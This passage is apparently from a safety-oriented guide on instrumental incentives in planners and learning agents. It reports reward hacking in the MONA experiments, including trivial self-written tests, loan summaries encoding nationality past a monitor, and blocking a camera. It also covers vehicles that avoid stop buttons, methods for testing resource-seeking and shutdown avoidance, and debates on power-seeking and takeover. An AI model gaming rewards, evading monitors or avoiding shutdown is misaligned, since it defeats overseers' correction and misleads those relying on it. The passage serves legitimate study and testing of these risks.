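The outer loop was meant to tune the learning rate, but step 3 also copies policies. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated, even though the rewards and the inner algorithm's discount rate had not changed. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

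The ranking can favour steady cooperators even when T = 1 and it uses only one step's reward, because an agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 at each step, while one that keeps defecting earns −1/2. An agent that has just switched to defecting earns 1/2, more than either, but only for one step. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with one that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only for T greater than 1.

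The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. A program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so predicting zero for both gave the lowest immediate error. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now, so it lowers the total error only if it later removes more than 0.25 of variance. Ordinary training produced the intended predictions of zero, while population-based training with a large population often produced predictions above 0.5.

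Population-based training is an unusually strong form of selection because it repeatedly copies the parameters that determine behaviour within a single run. Krueger and colleagues contrast it with tuning methods that set only hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and so influence behaviour indirectly. Tuning a receding-horizon planner affects behaviour more directly than tuning a learning rate, because the planner's cost weights determine its plan. But a team that compares five versions by hand applies far less selection than a program that ranks a thousand agents every few steps.

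### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping. They trained N learners in N copies of the environment and moved every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner to arrive, improving that competitor's ranking instead of its own. If N is larger than T, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

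Context swapping reduced the unintended behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, except when the population was small and the interval very short. With 10 learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made users more interested in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders and selected them every 10 steps for how accurately they predicted clicks. Selection made accuracy rise faster than training alone did, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

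Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so the result is only about how much selection increased them. Selection increased the shifts only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. At low accuracy, the shifts were smaller with selection than without it. Context swapping did not significantly change the shifts under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the simulation diverged, so the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another.

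A company could apply the idea to a fleet by rotating software versions among its vehicles, but each swap would have to happen before the benefit it is meant to redirect. Swapping at the end of each shift wouldn't help with the ten-minute stops, because the version that avoided a stop would still make the extra deliveries in that shift.

### Retraining on the planner's own data

A learner can also pick up long-run behaviour without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran the cooperation test with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. The discount rate was again 0, and the agent chose a random action 10% of the time and its best-rated action otherwise. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, and the cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

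The cause was the agent's own data, which contained many cases of cooperating after cooperating, with a reward of 0, and of defecting after defecting, with a reward of −1/2, because the agent tended to repeat its actions. The average for the current action therefore included the effects of earlier ones. This happened only when the researchers started the agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

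A planner that retrains its cost estimates on its own logs could make the same mistake. Suppose a vehicle runs on time because it keeps to quiet aisles for most of the day. If its logs don't record the earlier choices, a retrained estimate may give quiet aisles a low immediate cost, although the benefit came from using them all morning. A learned value function can include later benefits by design, but here they would enter an estimate that the engineers believe covers a single step.

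Retraining can also remove useful caution. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted a lower pneumonia risk for asthma patients because doctors had already been treating them more aggressively. Treating them less aggressively because of that prediction would put them at risk. Similarly, a car that slows at a blind corner records few near misses there, and a model trained on those records may predict that the corner is safe at full speed. The loss of caution would then come from an error in the model rather than from any benefit to the planner.

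### Training one step at a time with an overseer's approval

If long-run results are the problem, developers can try to keep them out of training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for doing this, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on its immediate reward plus the expected value $v$ of everything that follows. MONA replaces that value with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

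$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a\; r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[v(s')]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a\; r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer gives this approval without seeing the action's outcome, so the agent can learn to prepare for the future only in ways the overseer expects to work.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each, while the third was a small grid world with up to 50 steps.

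| Environment | Intended behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten good tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Repeats one trivial test, then writes code that passes only that | Writes varied tests and better code |
| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hides the nationality in the tone of the summary | Ignores nationality |
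| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode | Blocks the camera with a box, then pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the two language-model environments, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first. On one problem that asked for a sorted list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

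The clearest numbers come from the loan data, which Farquhar and colleagues constructed so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4, and the ordinarily trained agent scored higher. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never penalised either agent, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

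The Camera Dropbox experiments also varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised. A longer horizon made blocking the camera more common, as the payoff threshold would suggest, because the agent needs time to block the camera and then push in both boxes. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, the hack appeared only at longer horizons. When approval was noisy, however, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

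### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained on the whole future. It gives up strategies that the overseer can't follow, including excellent ones as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake and an overseer would probably not have approved in advance. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they considered the risks still limited, and recommended better monitoring first.

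MONA also has a proven minimum level of performance. If the approval equals the value of continuing as a given expert would, an agent that optimises it perfectly earns at least as much as the expert. So MONA can do better than imitation, though only by improving on the expert one step at a time.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when approval comes from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. In the original team's released data, which Heath analysed without repeating the training, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the task by blocking the camera and scoring twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA with perfect approval hacked in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict intended behaviour and hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval.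 The best agent trained with this approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The best agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent competent or cause the hacking to return.

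### How approval can bring long-run aims back

Approval plays the same role in MONA's formula as a terminal value does in a one-step planner, so Farquhar and colleagues prove that exact approval makes the agent optimal over the entire task. That agent would have all the instrumental incentives of one that plans to the end, even though each training update concerns only one step.

Real overseers are less accurate, but they may still include long-run benefits in their ratings without meaning to. Suppose an overseer rates the warehouse vehicle's moves by how many deliveries they expect it to complete that shift. Staying away from the stop buttons will get a good rating, because each stop delays the vehicle by ten minutes. An overseer who considers whether the vehicle should be avoiding the buttons can give the same move a bad rating, and MONA passes on either judgement.

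The danger grows when approval depends on actual results. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the language model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the agent received the resulting reward as its approval. Training still covered a single step, yet the agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, because this influenced the frozen model. A short-sighted learner acquired a longer strategy through the signal used to evaluate it, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

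Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval roughly by safety. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. Overseers could also predict how useful the action would be to the agent, which allows more strategies. Delegating the prediction to a market is riskier, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without explaining why. Simulating the outcome is riskier still. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates the approval from that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

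Even with MONA, the safest method, the agent has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. In the causal diagrams described earlier, a path still runs from the action to the approval, although none runs through later states or rewards. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Developers could also undo the protection outside the training run. If they trained twenty MONA agents and released the one with the highest total reward, they would again be selecting agents by their long-run outcomes.

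### What to check in a deployed planner

This check needs the development history, because the cost function and the code don't record why engineers preferred one version to another. It should establish which metric or informal reason, such as "this one kept getting stopped", decided the choice. A metric that falls whenever people intervene, such as deliveries per shift, favours versions that avoid intervention by any available means. Deliveries per hour of permitted operation doesn't favour them, because a vehicle that loses an hour to stops has the same rate as one that avoids them, or a slightly better rate if the other vehicle's detours take time.

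The time span of the metric matters as much as the planning window. Scores from separate 15-second simulations leave out any later benefit, while a month of fleet results can reflect charging, wear and how often people take over. More versions and more rounds of selection give more opportunity to find a later benefit. Engineers may also have tuned the horizon or the discount rate, in which case the payoff threshold applies to the values they chose.

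A planner can influence the training data for its learned parts if that data comes from its own fleet's logs, but not if it comes from a fixed set of recordings of human drivers. The effect may be hard to notice. For example, if a vehicle has stopped passing within reach of workers, its logs will contain almost no uses of the stop button, so the next model will have few examples from which to learn what the button does.

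## How to test a planner and read the result

A planner's code, model and development history can reveal a possible incentive, but the tester has to run the planner to see how often it acts on that incentive and under how many cost functions. In a simulation, the tester adds a resource that the planner could use but doesn't need, runs the planner under many cost functions, and counts how often it takes the resource. The same test works for shutdown if the simulator contains a stop that the planner can avoid.

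### Setting up the test

1. Put the optional resource in the simulator, such as a charged spare battery. No cost function in the test should reward having it, because the test concerns means and not goals.
2. Put a useless item, such as a dead battery, at the same distance and make it equally hard to get. Swap the two positions at random between runs.
3. Draw many cost functions while keeping the machine, model, horizon, action set and search method fixed.
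4. Run the whole planner, including its replanning, under each cost function, and record what the machine actually takes.
5. Compare the rate for the resource with the rate for the useless item.
6. Change one feature of the planner and repeat the test with the same cost functions.

The dead battery shows how often the machine picks things up for reasons unrelated to charge. If it takes the charged battery in 60% of runs and the dead one in 55%, most of those pickups have little to do with the charge. The tester should also check that the charged battery lowers the cost in the simulator and not only in the planner's model, since one modelling error can make a planner repeat the same useless behaviour under many cost functions.

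The tester can draw the cost functions in two useful ways. The first is to divide the possible outcomes into groups, give each group a score, and shuffle the scores. This matches the theorems' definition of "most", and Turner and Tadepalli show that counting shuffles can work for planners that are far from optimal. The second is to draw the weights from the range that engineers would consider for this machine. A resource may be useful for most shuffled scores but for few of the engineers' cost functions, or the reverse, so reporting both rates is useful.

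Counting successful plans instead of results can mislead a tester. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller whose objective scores only its distance from the goal at the end of the planning window. Even when the goal was one block of actions away, its plans came closest only at the fifth and last block. Replanning resets that deadline each time, so the controller may never arrive, like the earlier planner that never collected its prize. A tester who looked only at the plans would still record a success in every cycle.

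The starting position also affects the rate, because a source of power can be too far out of the way for most goals, as TurnTrout's school-leaver example showed. A tester who always starts the robot beside the battery will get a higher rate than one who starts it across the room.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested language-model agents while varying eight conditions, including how useful the instrumental behaviour was and whether the legitimate way to finish the task was blocked. The behaviour was relatively rare across 1,680 samples from ten models. A tester can adapt the blocked-route condition to a planner by closing the direct path to its target and checking whether it then takes a resource that it did not take when the path was open.

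### How many cost functions to use

The fork described earlier has a known answer. A planner with H = 2 that scores only its final state should choose the corridor over "off" for 75% of reward functions. With 200 independently drawn reward functions, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{200}}\approx 0.031,$$

or about 3 percentage points. The measured rate will therefore usually fall between 69% and 81%, which is easy to tell from 50%. As a control, the tester can replace the three rooms with one. The robot then has as far to go but gains no extra choice, and the expected rate falls to 50%.

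Detecting smaller effects takes more runs. At a true rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points with 200 cost functions, so a result of 55% could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 cost functions, it falls to about 1.25 points, and a 5-point difference becomes clear.

Using the same reward functions for both versions of a planner makes the comparison more precise. When the horizon at the fork rises from 1 to 2, the planner's choice changes from "off" to the corridor for 30% of reward functions and the other way for 5%, so the rate of choosing the corridor rises by 25 percentage points. The standard error of that increase is 3.8 points with one shared set of 200 reward functions, but 4.7 with two separate sets.

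In a very small world, such as the fork with its 24 possible reward assignments, the tester can try every shuffle, which leaves no sampling error.

If the planner never takes the resource under 200 cost functions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Running one cost function 200 times with different random seeds measures only how reliably the search finds the plan. Repeating the test in new surroundings matters too. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) warns that a measured rate of instrumental behaviour in a language model doesn't establish that the behaviour would persist across contexts, and the same is true of a planner tested in only one warehouse.

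### Changing one thing at a time

The earlier resource example can be a trial run because the correct rates are known in advance. The resource takes 3 steps to get, costs $c$ in total and then saves $s$ per step, with $c$ and $s$ drawn independently between 0 and 1. The useless item costs the same and saves nothing, so a planner that finds the lowest-cost plan should never take it.

| Version of the planner | Expected rate for the resource |
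|---|---|
| H = 3, no terminal value | 0% |
| H = 4, no terminal value | 50% |
| H = 7, no terminal value | 88% |
| H = 3, with a terminal value that covers the next 4 steps | 88% |
| H = 7, with a model that leaves out the saving | 0% |
| H = 7, with one attempt and a search that finds the plan half the time | 44% |

If the planner with H = 3 and no terminal value takes the resource in 20% of runs, the test is flawed. The resource may lie on the planner's ordinary route, or one of the cost functions may directly reward taking it.

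Changing only the horizon is difficult. *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that a longer horizon gives a planner more foresight but also more variables to search over. Its experiments kept the time between decisions and the length of the evaluation fixed, so every planner faced the same problem. The effect of the horizon still depended on the search method. On a pendulum task with H = 10, one sampling-based planner succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and another in none.

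*HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning horizon of a trained system. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual horizon of 6. A resource test could show a similar pattern, with the rate rising and then falling as the window grows. The fall wouldn't mean the incentive had weakened, because a longer window can't make a lasting saving smaller. To look for the cause, the tester can draw more samples, and then let the planner use the simulator itself as its model.

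A terminal value can hide the effect of the horizon's length. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a planner with a learned terminal value did much better with a horizon of 5 than with a horizon of 1, but a horizon of 9 brought no lasting improvement over 5. A tester who compared only 5 and 9 might conclude that long-term consequences didn't affect this planner's choices, when the terminal value already accounted for them. Testers should run short and long horizons both with and without the terminal value.

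### Where power lies in a maze

In a related 2022 experiment, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo measured POWER, the best achievable future reward, averaged over many reward functions, in every cell of small simulated mazes. The agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was, and each cell's reward was an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. They repeated the measurement at discount rates from 0.01 to 0.99.

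At a discount factor of 0.01, only the next step matters. POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. At 0.99, POWER was concentrated at a few central cells from which the agent could quickly reach the rest of the maze. Two junctions that offered the same number of moves could differ in POWER, for example because the agent could reach every cell within 7 steps from one but needed at least 10 steps to reach the farthest cell from the other.

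A three-by-three grid shows why. For a very short-sighted agent, POWER is the average of the highest reward among the cells it can occupy next. The agent has three such cells in a corner, four at the middle of an edge and five in the centre, so POWER is 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. A very far-sighted agent can reach the best of all nine cells from anywhere and stay there, so POWER is close to 9/10 in every cell. POWER is still slightly higher in the centre because the agent gets to the best cell sooner.

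The concentration of POWER at high discount rates therefore reflects fairly small differences. At a discount rate of 0.99, the earlier bound on moves that an agent can undo limits the difference in POWER between neighbouring cells to at most 0.01. Harris and Suo's animation rescales its colours at each discount rate, so it shows where POWER is highest but not by how much.

*Summary of the sequence* also reports that two agents with unrelated goals tended to compete unless the experimenters worked to align those goals. This fits the maze result, since far-sighted agents with different goals all benefit from the same few central cells.

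Harris and Suo computed optimal policies, not receding-horizon ones, so their maps don't show where a planner with a five-step window would go. Such a planner may never reach a central cell that would help it later. Their code is public under the name POWERplay, according to LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* page. A tester could therefore replace the optimal policy with a real planner and average the reward it earns from each cell. The tester could also place one resource near the planner and another at a distant central cell to see whether its choices follow the short-sighted map or the far-sighted one.

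### Counting options with empowerment

Empowerment measures options without using any reward functions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its own sensors through the world. If $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading after the last one, $n$-step empowerment is

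$$\mathfrak{E}_n=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. In a deterministic world whose states the agent can tell apart, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach in exactly $n$ steps.

In the fork example, a robot in "off" can reach one state, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1=0$ bits. From the corridor it can reach three rooms, which gives $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits. POWER ranks the two states the same way, at 1/2 and 3/4. But with 1,000 rooms instead of three, the corridor's POWER would rise only to 0.999, while its empowerment would rise to nearly 10 bits. POWER levels off because extra rooms soon stop improving the best reward much, whereas empowerment grows by one bit each time the number of rooms doubles.

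Klyubin and colleagues found that two-step empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze ranged from 1.58 to 3.70 bits, or 3 to 13 reachable cells. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or about 23 to 85 cells. They also noted that an agent's empowerment would drop to zero if a predator killed it, because all its actions would then have the same effect.

Measuring empowerment also shows how little control the car with five accelerations gets from its millions of action sequences. Ten-step sequences could transmit at most 23.2 bits, but the resulting positions and speeds can carry at most 12.9 bits. If the sensor records only position, to the nearest metre, the car can produce only five different readings, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits.

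The result depends heavily on what the sensor records. An agent on an open grid had a five-step empowerment of 5.93 bits, and adding a box it could push raised this to as much as 7.79 bits. The box added nothing when the sensor didn't record its position. Similarly, a low value for a warehouse vehicle could mean that its state leaves out the workers it affects, so the tester should calculate empowerment with a sensor that records everything the tester cares about.

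Empowerment also counts useless abilities. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's companion paper, *Empowerment*, gives the example of a creature that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. The flash increases its empowerment even if it serves no purpose. The later introduction *Empowerment* (2013) explains that empowerment measures only what an agent could do, not what it will do. It can therefore help the tester decide where to put the resource, but it can't replace running the planner.

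### Keeping options open without threatening anyone

A careful planner routinely preserves options. A car that travels at 15 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop. If a stalled lorry is 35 metres ahead, the car can still stop in time, but at 20 metres it can't. Nearly every driving cost function that penalises collisions favours keeping the longer distance, so a test that treated free road ahead as a resource would count it as a strongly convergent means.

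Engineers can build in the same caution with a terminal constraint. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends some condition on the end of the window as part of good model predictive control. If that condition requires the car to keep its distance, keeping its distance isn't an instrumental choice. The tester can remove the condition and see whether the planner still keeps its distance.

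Empowerment can also measure how the behaviour affects other people's options, which determines whether it threatens anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates empowerment for a human and treats the robot's behaviour as part of the environment. Suppose a worker can decide whether the warehouse vehicle keeps moving by pressing the stop button or leaving it alone. The worker has 1 bit of empowerment over the vehicle's motion. If the vehicle moves out of reach, both choices have the same result and the worker has 0 bits. A car that stays 35 metres from the lorry doesn't reduce anyone's empowerment in this way.

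The comparison is equally useful for shared resources. A vehicle that occupies a building's only free charging dock prevents every other vehicle from charging there, but if the building has ten free docks, the others can still charge. The test would give the same rate in both buildings, although the vehicle blocks others only in the first.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that some resource or other means would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to seek it. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish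 the third claim, which the argument for existential risk needs.

The gap between the first two claims comes from an agent's other values. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The only comparable limits on a receding-horizon planner are the objective terms and constraints that engineers give it. If its search finds a better-scoring plan that uses a resource, it starts on that plan. This kind of planner is therefore likely to pursue a resource that is useful to it, provided that the search works and later planning runs continue the plan.

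Much more evidence is needed to show that a planner would seek resources to a catastrophic degree, and the tester can gather some of that evidence by raising the resource's cost. In the resource example with $d=3$ and $s=1$, a planner with H = 20 and no terminal value will take the resource only if the total cost is less than 17, however long the machine runs. The tester can also make taking the resource harm a bystander who is not included in the cost function. If the planner still takes the resource at the same rate, the harm doesn't affect its choice. That result may justify a new safeguard, but it isn't evidence that the planner could disempower anyone beyond its reach.

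Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can move among but never leave. The theorems would then favour Dreamland for most shuffled rewards. Anyone who accepts this result has an easy way to make agents harmless, while anyone who replies that a sensible agent would treat all these states alike gives up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

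For an engineered planner, the reply is to check which states the cost function can distinguish. If it gives every Dreamland state the same cost, those states count as one outcome. Splitting "off" into twelve states, as in the earlier example, therefore lowers the rate only if the cost functions in the test give those states different costs.

Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about how a real agent will behave by shuffling goals, because an agent acts on the values it has. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't just luck that he doesn't prefer the reverse. An advanced agent that had learned some morality from good training data would be in a similar position.

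This reassurance applies least to planners with hand-written cost functions. Thorstad accepts that dramatic errors are easy to explain when people must turn their goals into simple, hard-coded instructions. A three-term driving cost function has no capacity for moral learning that could correct an omission. But his objection applies to shuffles that engineers would never write, so the rate under the engineers' own range of weights is a better guide to a particular machine.

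A planner can also avoid shutdown without any general bias towards power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent whose goal requires continued operation is by definition less successful if it is shut down before the horizon. This explains why nearly every cost function for a delivery vehicle might favour avoiding a stop, even though a quarter of the shuffled rewards at the fork favour "off". A planner without a terminal value has this reason to avoid a stop only if the stop would begin inside its planning window. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the step from resisting shutdown to causing a catastrophe needs substantial extra assumptions, such as that the agent's other goals can outweigh human welfare. A high rate in the off-state test is not evidence for any of these assumptions.

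### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility with unknown goals, and he describes each situation by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. One situation gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the more powerful situation. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the situation with the larger set.

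Survival often meets the weaker condition, because an agent that keeps running can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been shut off. A warehouse vehicle that avoids the stop button can still brake to a halt whenever its cost function favours that. But at the fork, the robot can't reach "off" from the corridor. Each direction gives up something the other offers, so finding out which is better for most reward functions requires counting them.

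In many situations even a count gives no general answer. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict agents' choices when we know almost nothing about their goals. In a version of his example, an agent chooses between two actions that affect the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One action lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest at 1/6. The table shows the expected utility of each action for two kinds of agent.

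| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses the action that rules out its one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent chooses the action that gives it the best chance of its one good outcome. Shuffling the scores doesn't help, because it only changes which outcome each agent rules out or favours. A tester who used only easy-to-please cost functions would measure a rate of 100% for the first action, and one who used only hard-to-please functions would measure 0%. The test is therefore worth repeating with differently shaped sets of scores, not only with shuffles of one set.

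This limit matters less for a machine whose possible cost functions are known. Tarsney notes that we can calculate exact probabilities once we specify how the agent's utilities are distributed. Engineers can often specify this for a planner, at least roughly, by listing the range of each weight. The resulting ranking holds for those ranges and may change if the machine gets a new kind of task.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no situation can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trying to gain near-absolute power would give it nearly 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. It would accept almost a 40% chance of failure. If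 it already expected 0.95, it would accept only about 5%. Tarsney expects convergence to have relatively little predictive value in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and can't bring anything close to complete control.

Gallow objects that a claim of this sort is uninteresting if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results aren't empty, because they imply that an agent may accept some loss or risk to gain power. His reply is persuasive, but how much an agent will accept depends on its goals and prospects, so a test should vary the loss or risk required.

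Near-absolute power can also be harmless. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all defer to anyone who suggested something else. Each has absolute power over the order, and nobody is worse off. A vehicle alone in an empty aisle is in a similar position if its model contains only its own location and its window is long enough to reach every part of the aisle. It can bring about any outcome its model represents, but it has no control over the people in the next aisle. Before reading a high score as a sign of danger, the tester should check which outcomes the score covers and whether anyone else needs a say in them.
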